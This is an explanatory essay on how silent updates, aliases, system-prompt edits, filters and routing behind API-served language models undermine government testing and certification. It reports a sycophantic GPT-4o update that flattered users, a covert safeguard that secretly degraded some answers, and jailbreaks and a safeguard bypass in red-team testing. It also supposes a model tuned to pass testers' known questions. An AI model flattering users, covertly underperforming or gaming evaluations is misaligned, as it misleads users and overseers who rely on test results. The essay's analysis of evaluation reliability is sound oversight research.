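# Silent model updates and the national testing of AI models served over an API

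## How a government tests a model it can only reach over the internet

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. The best-known ones are commercial services. The company behind the model (the provider) runs it on its own computers, and users send questions and receive answers over the internet but never get a copy of the model. Such a model is API-served. An API, or application programming interface, is a connection through which one piece of software sends requests to another.

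Public bodies in several countries now test AI services, since people ask them about medicines, taxes and elections. Such a body may publish a warning or issue a certificate, which here means any official finding that a tested service meets a requirement and that others later rely on. However, the provider can change the service at any time and keep its name. A silent update is a change that affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines the term in much this way. Over months, changes, whether announced or not, can add up to version drift, where the service behaves differently under the same name. It is then unclear how much a government can truthfully certify about it.

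### What stands behind a model's name

The core of a model is its weights, the learned numbers (billions of them, in large models) from which it computes what text is likely to come next. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these "open-weight" models. The providers of the leading commercial models mostly keep their weights private.

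The answer a user reads depends on both the model's weights and what the provider puts around them, including instructions, filters, search tools and other software. Together these make up the served system. The system prompt is the part of it that a provider or app developer places before the user's own words, with standing instructions about tone, facts and limits. Adding one sentence there, such as an order never to state a dose for a child, could turn a useful medical answer into a refusal without changing the weights.

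A company's chatbot app and its API can behave differently partly because of the system prompt. According to *System prompts*, a page in Anthropic's documentation, the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt that Anthropic revises periodically, and these revisions do not apply to the API. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that it does not publish. A tester who uses the API is therefore testing a different system from the one the public uses in the apps, and cannot fully reconstruct the difference.

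A programmer sends each API request to an endpoint, which is one address and model name at one provider. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model and usually has its own name. The name in a request can instead be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot at any time. Requesting a named snapshot instead of an alias is called pinning.

OpenAI's chat-latest is an unusually clear example of an alias. The name leads to the model now in use in ChatGPT, and OpenAI warns on its *Chat Latest* page that it will regularly update the underlying snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new snapshots under that name on May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. The description of the alias also changed. In June it stood for the "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and in August for the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. The model page lists no snapshot name other than chat-latest,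 so a customer who tested the model in June can't request that version again by name.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, whose weights Anthropic commits not to change. OpenAI's page for *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, lists only one snapshot, and its name, gpt-6-astra, is also undated. Chatbot users get less information. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven providers that run both an API and a chatbot, and found none that disclosed which dated snapshot was serving the chatbot.

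### From prompts to a published finding

An auditor on good terms with a provider may get to test a model before its release, but most outsiders do not. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, most of them run by researchers rather than governments. None documented access to a model before release or to the internals of a proprietary system. Several relied on free credits from providers, which run out. Findings about commercial models came only after the provider had decided to release them.

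States are in a similar position, and some are in a weaker one. Adan and colleagues also coded who did what in three joint tests by an international network of government institutes (since late 2025 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science). In the most recent test, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three. The same is true of Canada, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. A national tester, meaning a public body that tests a model for its own country, may therefore know exactly what it wants to test and still depend on someone else to run the test.

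The work follows a fairly standard course. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-documented example, the network's multilingual exercise. The institutes first chose what to test for: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means wording a request to trick a model into breaking its safety rules. They took about 700 English prompts from existing collections and translated them into nine languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, to produce more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore's institute fixed the settings, sent the prompts and collected the answers.

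A separate language model then judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People fluent in the language judged the same answers, and their verdict counted where the two disagreed. On average, safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English results. In Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, for instance, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. An English-only test would have missed this, which is a good argument for countries doing their own testing. Vij and colleagues add that literal translation is not enough and that prompts need to be adapted to each culture. Their reported results come from a single run per language.

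Both models in that exercise, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, were open-weight. Australia and Japan could therefore rerun the tests in two of the languages, in slightly different computing environments, and know that they were using the same weights. Someone testing a model over an API cannot be sure that two runs used the same weights.

Before the parliamentary election of October 29, 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested four well-known chatbots as the public uses them, comparing them with two established online voting guides. The test used 200 voter profiles per party, according to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025). *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), published a week before the vote, reported that the chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first, the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, in over 56 percent of cases. One chatbot did so more than 80 percent of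 the time. The authority called the advice unreliable.

In 2026 a Dutch minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the report was part of the reason for talks with companies that offer language models as a service. People normally use official findings later, for their own purposes, and assume that the findings still describe the product. The companies may well have changed their chatbots in the meantime, and nobody could have learned that from the October figures.

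### Two claims in one certificate

Anyone who certifies a product claims that a system passed the test and that the system people use later is the same one. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls the first claim substantive and the second referential. Either can fail without the other. A sloppy test can produce a false substantive claim about a product that never changes. If the provider replaces a well-tested product the next day, the substantive claim is still true of the tested version, but the referential claim is false because that version is no longer available.

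When testers can only reach a model over the internet, it is hard for them to tell why a result failed to replicate. If a second team repeats a published test through the same endpoint and gets a worse result, the first team may have made a mistake, the two methods may differ, or the provider may have changed the system. The second team could rule out a change to the system if model names reliably referred to fixed systems.

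Older kinds of security audit mostly avoid this problem. An auditor of firmware, the software built into a device such as an infusion pump, examines one file and records its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that in practice changes if anyone alters the file at all. Two years later, a hospital can compute the hash of the file in its own pump and compare it with the recorded one to find out whether the auditor examined the same file, though the audit itself may still be wrong.

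The hospital can do this because it has the file. Customers of a model served over an API don't have the file, and a hash of the weights would not cover the system prompt, the filters or the other parts of the service. Replicate, a company that hosts models for others, has something close to the firmware arrangement. Abraham and Bucknall found that it identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available. They found no equivalent at the other fifteen providers and hosts they studied.

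Ristea and Mavroudis turn the referential claim into a definition. It needs an identifier *i*, such as a model name, and a configuration *s*, which is the served system in one particular state. A resolution *r* is whatever leads from the name to a configuration: for an API-served model, the provider's own machinery. The context *C* is the range of circumstances in which people want to rely on the claim, and each *c* is one occasion within it, with its own date, place and user. Stability is then a single condition:

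stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds when *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*, with the same *s* each time.

A name has what Ristea and Mavroudis call referential stability if everyone who uses it reaches the same configuration, at any time and place that a claim that relies on it is meant to cover. The claim is bound if the name is stable and still leads to a configuration. The second condition is needed because a name that the provider has withdrawn also counts as stable, since it leads to nothing every time. A claim that fails either condition is unbound. It may be true of the system that the tester examined, but later users can't reliably get from the name back to that system.

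A name like ChatGPT may refer to the same model for an afternoon but not for a year, and it may refer to different models for different users. When OpenAI began adding GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026, it included eligible paid plans but not free or logged-out users. Testing ChatGPT on a paid account that week would have revealed little about the model other users were getting.

The definition could also be too strict to be useful. Providers adjust their services constantly, as part of ordinary maintenance, and if every new server counted as a new configuration, no certificate would stay bound for long. Ristea and Mavroudis deal with this by counting only components that may materially affect the behaviour under test. That seems right, but it means that the same change can undo one certificate and leave another alone. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6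 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had weakened their understanding of images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A tester who had asked the models to read X-rays would have needed to start again, whereas one who had sent only written questions probably would not. In this case OpenAI announced the change and described its scope. Without an announcement a tester has to judge whether a change is material before knowing that there was one. (Laws differ, too, over which changes are large enough to count.)

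### The ministry's chatbot

In this invented example, a health ministry wants to know whether a popular chatbot gives safe medical advice in the country's main languages. In January its staff write 500 prompts about matters that come up in local clinics: a feverish infant, a missed dose of malaria tablets, painkillers and alcohol. Typing them into the app would take days, so the staff send them through the API, using the alias that the provider recommends for its current chat model. Doctors grade the answers, and enough pass for the ministry to publish a one-year certificate under the brand name that people know from the app.

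The ministry can see the 500 answers and any information the provider attaches to them, typically including a model name. It can also read the provider's public documentation and changelog. It should keep a record of its prompts, settings, grades and sending times, because nobody else will have them.

The ministry cannot see the weights, the filters or the app's full system prompt. It also cannot see how the provider routes requests, and Abraham and Bucknall found no provider in their sample that discloses this in its API responses. The provider supplies the model name returned with each answer, and the ministry has no independent way to check it.

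The referential claim is therefore in some doubt before the end of January. The ministry tested the API but certified the app, and it does not know whether all 500 answers came from one configuration, since a provider may be trying out two versions on different users at once. The ministry also chose an alias, so the provider can point it to a new snapshot in February without breaking any promise.

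In June a nurse wonders whether she can still rely on the certificate. If the ministry had certified a firmware file, she could compare hashes, but she can't do that with a model she reaches over the internet. The ministry can repeat the whole test on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every conversation as if the system might be uncertified. Ristea and Mavroudis consider both options burdensome. If the ministry repeats the 500 prompts and fewer answers pass, it cannot tell from the two pass rates alone whether the provider changed something, the doctors graded more strictly, or the difference is due to chance.

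## What can change while the product name stays the same

When the ministry's pass rate falls in June, the provider may have put a new model behind the old name. It may instead have added a line to the system prompt, tightened a filter, moved traffic to other chips, or begun to send medical questions to a different model. Abraham and Bucknall observe that governance frameworks focus mainly on the model itself, although many changes after release happen elsewhere in the served system. Testers have to distinguish these changes because they leave different traces and because asking for a fixed snapshot prevents only some of them.

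### New weights under an old name

Providers retrain released models to add newer information, correct unwanted behavior or make a chatbot more pleasant. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on one subject can also alter a model's answers on others. A tester may therefore find changed answers on a subject the provider did not intend to affect.

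In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under the same name. For each one it trained the model further on good sample answers and then applied reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in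 check.

The update did well on OpenAI's test sets and in an A/B test, in which a company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who had talked with the model at length said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the test results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. A fixed set of questions mostly catches the problems its writers had in mind, and the ministry's tests would have the same limit. Doctors who grade 500 single answers for correct doses could easily pass a model that backs down when a worried parent argues with it.

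OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, a GPT-4o user could have been served the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and the old weights again. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT.

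An improvement to a model can make a test result just as outdated. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated October 27, the update cut the share of responses that fell short of the company's standard by 65 to 80 percent. A September assessment of how ChatGPT treats distressed users would therefore understate how well it treated them after the update.

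A provider can also alter the weights without any training, by storing them at lower precision to save money. This is called quantization. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits it takes up 35, so the provider needs fewer chips to run it. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round each weight to one of them. Many answers may stay the same. The rounding matters most when two possible next words are almost equally likely, because a slight shift can then change which one the model picks.

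Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) list quiet quantization among the things a provider might do to cut costs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. This clear motive doesn't prove that any provider has done it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic attribute their best-known failures of 2025 to other causes. Companies that host other developers' models are harder to judge. Abraham and Bucknall found that incomplete disclosure of quantization was one of the main gaps in what these hosts tell their customers.

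### One line in the prompt

Retraining takes time and testing, whereas a system prompt is text that someone can edit in a minute. That is why OpenAI used the system prompt for its Sunday-night repair. For the same reason, a careless or ill-intentioned edit can also reach the public quickly.

In three incidents in 2025, a modified system prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, reached users, according to Chauvin and colleagues. The company blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and the other on a bad update. In the May incident, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. The rogue-employee explanation is xAI's own, and it isn't altogether reassuring, since it implies that one employee could rewrite the instructions of a chatbot with a very large audience.

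The prompt altered in the May incident belonged to the version of Grok on X. The effect would have been hard to miss there, but a tester sending questions to a Grok model over the API might have noticed nothing.

Most prompt edits are less dramatic than this and harder to spot. In April 2026 Anthropic explained why users had been complaining about Claude Code, its tool for writing and editing software with Claude. One cause was an added instruction to keep text between the model's actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the instruction was meant to make a new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy, and several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. The company shipped the change on April 16. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing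 lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and found a 3 percent drop on one test. They withdrew the instruction on April 20. On the ministry's 500 prompts, a 3 percent drop would be about 15 answers, few enough to attribute to chance.

The other two causes were in the app's settings and software. On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model works through a problem before it answers, because the model sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic told users about the change in the app, but most kept the new default and many found the tool less intelligent, so the company reversed it on April 7. On March 26 it changed the software to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, and Claude seemed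 forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

These changes overlapped, and each affected a different share of users, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's staff at first could not reproduce it. One user, Stella Laurenzo, could identify a specific change because she had records. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim she made but closely matches the symptoms she reported. A ministry could not do this kind of analysis if it had kept only its pass rates.

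None of the three changes affected the API, so the app could have deteriorated for six weeks while an API test like the ministry's gave the same result every time.

### The same weights on different machines

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was a static file, that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same copy and ran the same software, and that the company saw no way for it to drift (quoted in Willison, 2024). His answer was reasonable but incomplete, as became clear from Anthropic's own service in August 2025.

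Turning a model's weights into an answer takes a lot of software and hardware. Software divides the calculation among many chips, a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular type of chip, and another step picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the probabilities that the model produces. Providers keep adjusting this software and hardware to gain speed, save money and add capacity. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and intended the answers to be equally good on all three.

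In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs got in the way. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's report:

- An error connected with the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once, sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, this affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
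- A wrong setting on the servers with Google chips corrupted the generation of tokens. It affected two Opus models from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A compiler bug interfered with the step that finds the most probable next tokens, and affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The symptoms included odd characters, broken code and poorer word choices. Anthropic's incident log from the time, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first bug to August 5 and its fix to September 4. Few requests were affected at first, but the number rose sharply from August 29. Anthropic opened an incident only in early September, about a month after the first bug appeared, and thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. The company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains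 recent Claude quality drop*.

The log lists the API among the affected services, so this time testers would have been exposed too. If the ministry had sent all 500 of its prompts during the worst hour, the routing error could have affected around 80 of them, but a few weeks earlier it might have affected only a few or none. Asking for a dated snapshot would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with the weights.

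Users often suspect that providers save computing power by weakening a model at busy times. Anthropic denied this in its 2025 report, saying that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Nobody outside the company can check this directly, but the bugs explain that summer's complaints without any deliberate weakening.

### Filters and stand-in models

Many providers pair a model with a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks the ones it flags as dangerous. A provider can use classifiers to turn one model into two products. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards.

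Anthropic has changed Fable 5's classifiers more than once without changing the product's name. After researchers at Amazon found a way to get past the safeguards and have the model identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic responded with a new classifier, described in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In August the company made its biology classifier less restrictive by rewriting the rules and retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that blocked biology requests fell by about 85 percent in its tests. Questions about how to interpret a lab result or what a symptom might mean were among those blocked less often.

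A health ministry that tested Fable 5 in July and again in late August could have found a large difference in the answers to many of the questions people ask in a clinic, which are the ones it cares about. Anthropic announced the updates and their dates, so they were not silent. But the ministry would have had to read the company's blog to learn of them, because the model name stayed the same.

A provider can route a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it, so the answer comes from a model the user didn't choose. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers sent flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The replacement model has since changed for some topics. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* names Opus 5 for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for cyberattack techniques. The classifiers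 check everything the model reads, including web search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

When Anthropic's apps switch models, users see a notice and the name of the model that wrote the answer. They can also turn automatic switching off. On the API, Fable 5 switches only if the customer has set this up. Otherwise, a flagged request returns a reason for stopping and no answer. A tester who counts refusals on the API will therefore overstate how often app users go without an answer.

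*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how switching models on flagged questions affected independent testing in June 2026. The testing company Vals AI published one set of scores with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent and ranked second by the first method, but scored 55.56 percent and ranked 94th by the second. Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

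Testers also trigger the filters far more often than ordinary users do, because they tend to ask hard questions about science and security. Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in one test of long, difficult assignments, although Anthropic had reported interventions in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A government institute that asks about poisons, viruses and hacking should expect to trigger the filters constantly and to learn less than it hoped about the model behind them.

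OpenAI tells users less about a switch. In September 2025 it began to test a system that moves sensitive or emotional conversations in ChatGPT to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5. Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT, said that the routing works message by message, that each switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder concluded that the switch becomes obvious only to users who ask. OpenAI later changed the destination, writing that it would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic mode or a model without extended reasoning.

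For a short time, Fable 5 had a safeguard that users could not see. If someone asked for help developing leading AI models, such as building the systems that train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but the safeguard was designed to make the answer worse. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's system card (the document in which a developer reports its safety tests), which lists possible methods: altering the user's prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal calculations to steer its output, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

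Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now openly go to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. The 319-page system card had disclosed the policy, but someone looking at a weak answer could not have known whether the safeguard or the model's own limits caused it. A tester who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research that week would have published a number that was too low, with no sign of a problem in the data.

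Sometimes a company reroutes requests only to keep a service running. In July 2026, requests to GPT-5.3-Codex began to fail at the provider that supplies the model to GitHub, and GitHub automatically rerouted traffic to limit the disruption. GitHub (2026) reported this on its status page, where a tester who knew to look could have found it.

### Who is asking

Ristea and Mavroudis note that users of one product may get different systems at the same time for ordinary reasons, including gradual rollouts, A/B tests, special versions for some jurisdictions and separate policies for some accounts. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollout took two days, so some users would have had the new version while others still had the old one. Anthropic's August change to the biology classifier reached its own apps and platform before it reached customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's clouds. A ministry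 that tested through one of those clouds in the meantime would have described a stricter filter than the one in the app.

An account's history can also affect which model answers. OpenAI's programming tool Codex has rerouted requests to a less capable model when they looked like suspicious cyber activity. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's guide to these checks, Vaughan (2026) explains that repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests, including harmless ones, until the user gets approval or the measure expires. He says users can tell from a notice in the product and the model name in the response log. In an earlier statement, which a user quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it was still planning such notices.

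This is a particular problem for government testers, whose job is to send suspicious requests. If an institute sends a model 100 hacking prompts on Monday and 400 harmless ones from the same account on Tuesday, a weaker model might answer Tuesday's prompts. It would help to record the model name returned with every answer and to use separate accounts for dangerous and harmless topics.

Organisations in Anthropic's trusted access programmes use models with some of the safeguards removed. A tester with this access may learn more about what the weights can do but less about what the public gets.

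On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and it did not restore Fable 5 until July 1. A foreign institute testing Fable 5 at the time would have had to stop for almost three weeks and then resume with a different cyber classifier in place.

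### Maintenance, accident and substitution

The evidence on why providers make silent updates points mostly to maintenance, though users tend to suspect a swap for something cheaper. The best count comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who sent a single letter to 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities returned for the next token. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They counted only large, abrupt shifts, so the total excludes any smaller changes. Their method works only where the provider returns these probabilities, and it does not cover chatbot apps.

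Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A customer who reaches an open-weight model through a host has no more control over the served system than any other API customer, though users might expect these models to be the most stable. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked several of the other companies what had happened. xAI and the host Fireworks did not reply. The hosts Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, which is consistent with maintenance.

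OpenAI's configurations changed despite its clean record. The company attaches a short label to some API answers, identifying the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels for six model names over two months and found that none of the names, including dated snapshots, had a stable configuration. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because they used different methods and did not cover the same endpoints. Together, they suggest that OpenAI may change its configurations often and that most changes have little effect on the answers.

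Accidents appear less often in the record, but they can do more harm and tend to last. Anthropic took weeks to find its bugs in 2025 and again in 2026, even with full access to its own systems. Both times, its usual tests missed the problem and users noticed it first.

Deliberate substitution is now common too, with providers openly sending some requests to another model. Anthropic does this with Fable 5 and Opus 5, and OpenAI has done it in ChatGPT and Codex. Publicly known cases of hidden substitution or weakening are much rarer. The clearest example is Fable 5's invisible safeguard. The early Codex rerouting comes close, since it seems to have begun before the notices were ready. Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a provider that tunes a new version to give the old answers to a tester's usual questions, but none of the incidents above fits that pattern.

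This record is biased, however, because most of the detailed accounts come from the providers themselves, often after users complained, and a company that swapped in a cheaper model and did it well would give users little to complain about. The evidence that maintenance is common is therefore much stronger than the evidence that secret substitution is rare. The distinction matters less for a certificate, because after an honest bug, as after a fraud, the system in use is no longer the one that was tested.

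The table sets out the layers from a tester's point of view. Its last column assumes that the customer can name a fixed snapshot and that the provider keeps its promise not to change the weights.

| What changes | Typical reason | What a tester can see | Does pinning hold it fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through training | Fresher information, corrections, a different manner | Shifts in style, refusals or accuracy, sometimes on unrelated subjects | Yes |
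| Weights, through quantization | Lower cost | Often very little | Only if the promise covers precision |
| System prompt | Tone, quick repairs, new product features | A sudden change in an app, often with no change on the API | No, for the provider's own apps |
| Default settings and app software | Speed and cost | Less thorough or more forgetful answers in the app | No |
| Inference software and hardware | Efficiency and capacity | Errors that come and go | No |
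| Filters | New forms of misuse, fewer false alarms | More or fewer refusals on one subject | No |
| Routing | Safety, outages | A notice, a label or a log entry, or in some cases nothing unless the user asks | Not reliably |
| Account, region and stage of rollout | Gradual release, enforcement, trusted access | Differences between accounts or platforms, if the tester compares them | Only the weights |

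## What version names and pinning guarantee

The ministry tested an alias in January, so the provider was free to put another model behind it in February. To avoid this, developers pin a snapshot, and a ministry can do the same. How much that helps depends on what the provider has promised about the snapshot and how long it stays available.

### What three companies promise

On its model pages, OpenAI tells customers that a snapshot locks in a specific version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". It doesn't say there how consistent they will remain, or for how long. The same sentence appears on the page for chat-latest, which offers no fixed version to lock in.

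Anthropic makes a narrower promise. It says it will not update "the weights or configuration of an existing model ID" and will release any new version under a new name. But it warns that the systems around the model can change, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each token. It tells customers who notice different behaviour under an unchanged name that such a change is the most likely cause.

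Google commits itself least. It advises most production apps to use a specific stable model, and adds that stable models "usually don't change".

Anthropic's wording is the most useful to a national tester because it separates what stays fixed from what may change. Outsiders can't check the promise, but if Anthropic keeps it, a ministry that pinned a Claude snapshot can rule out new weights as the reason for a lower pass rate in June. OpenAI may well mean the same thing but doesn't say so explicitly. Anthropic's current promise is narrower and easier to believe than the one in its 2025 *All models*, which described snapshots with the same date as "identical across all platforms" and unchanging.

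For aliases, the companies mainly promise notice of changes. Google replaces the model behind a "latest" name with every new release and emails customers two weeks beforehand. The replacement can be a stable, preview or experimental version, although Google considers experimental models generally unsuitable for production. According to a copy of Google's changelog kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google released gemini-3.5-flash on May 19, 2026, and pointed gemini-flash-latest to it the same day. Customers who used the alias may have received the two weeks' notice, but they had no time to test the released version before their applications began using it.

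In 2025 Anthropic usually moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, so for some days a tester could not be sure which version an alias reached. OpenAI handled one such move well. On January 13, 2026, it pointed gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, at a December snapshot and named the October snapshot in its changelog for anyone who still needed it. It shut down the October snapshot in July.

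The Chinese developer DeepSeek has repeatedly changed the model behind a single alias. Abraham and Bucknall traced the name deepseek-chat, introduced in May 2024, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. At that rate, about one release every two months, a one-year certificate for deepseek-chat would have spanned about six releases. DeepSeek once upgraded both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder to the same new model, V2.5, and kept both names so that existing programs would continue to work. DeepSeek published the versions and dates, so these were not silent updates, but a user who knew only the name could not have told from it that the model had changed.

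A version number in a model's name does not guarantee that the name will keep pointing to the same model. In March 2026 OpenAI re-pointed gpt-5.3-chat-latest to the model ChatGPT was then using. People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a name without a date must be an alias. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that claude-sonnet-4-6 leads to the latest version. Even specialists can make this mistake. Abraham and Bucknall use claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage, though they correctly describe names of that generation as immutable in another.

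### The app has nothing to pin

The ministry certified an app, but pinning is a feature of the API, and consumer chatbots don't let users request a dated snapshot. The providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample do not disclose which snapshot their chatbots use, so the ministry could not reliably choose the matching one on the API.

Even a test of the right API snapshot would have missed changes made only in the app. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company rewrote part of the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT to make its default personality more conversational. A pinned API snapshot would not have received the new instructions. Tone may matter a good deal to a ministry interested in how a chatbot talks to a frightened parent.

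OpenAI also removes models from ChatGPT and the API on different schedules. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13, but it made no change to the API at that time. A tester could therefore have kept testing GPT-4o through the API and publishing accurate results about it after OpenAI had stopped offering it in ChatGPT.

Testing OpenAI's chat aliases is the closest option to testing ChatGPT over the API, but the aliases are poorly suited to certification. OpenAI released gpt-5.3-chat-latest on March 3, 2026, moved it to a newer model on March 16, and shut the alias down on August 10. A ministry that began a two-week test on the release date would have tested two models, and its one-year certificate would still have been valid when the alias was shut down.

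### What changes around a pinned model

On February 3, 2026, OpenAI changed the software that runs GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex so that they answered about 40 percent faster. It told customers that the model and its weights were unchanged. The answers probably hardly changed either, but Anthropic's 2025 bugs arose in the same kind of software, and a tester would have had to repeat the test to be sure.

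In March, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI also fixed a bug in the model's image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers the model can process. OpenAI described the bug as small, said results might improve for some uses, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. When it fixed an image fault in GPT-6 Sol and Luna that September, it advised customers to rerun their evaluations. The later fault may have been worse. But OpenAI decided which fix warranted retesting, and a ministry that had used GPT-5.4 to read photographs of medicine labels might have decided differently.

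Filters matter more. Anthropic lists safety classifiers among the things that can change, so it didn't break a promise when it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August.

Companies can also serve the same model in different ways. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI's own API does not have it. They also cite gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The host Together AI discloses that it serves the model in a compressed format called MXFP4, but Groq, another host, does not disclose the precision it uses. A hospital that buys the model through one company can't simply rely on a test the ministry ran through another.

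### When the snapshot disappears

Snapshots cost money to keep running, and providers retire them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets minimum notice periods of six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants such as the chat aliases, and as little as two weeks for previews. OpenAI may give less notice if safety or compliance requires it.

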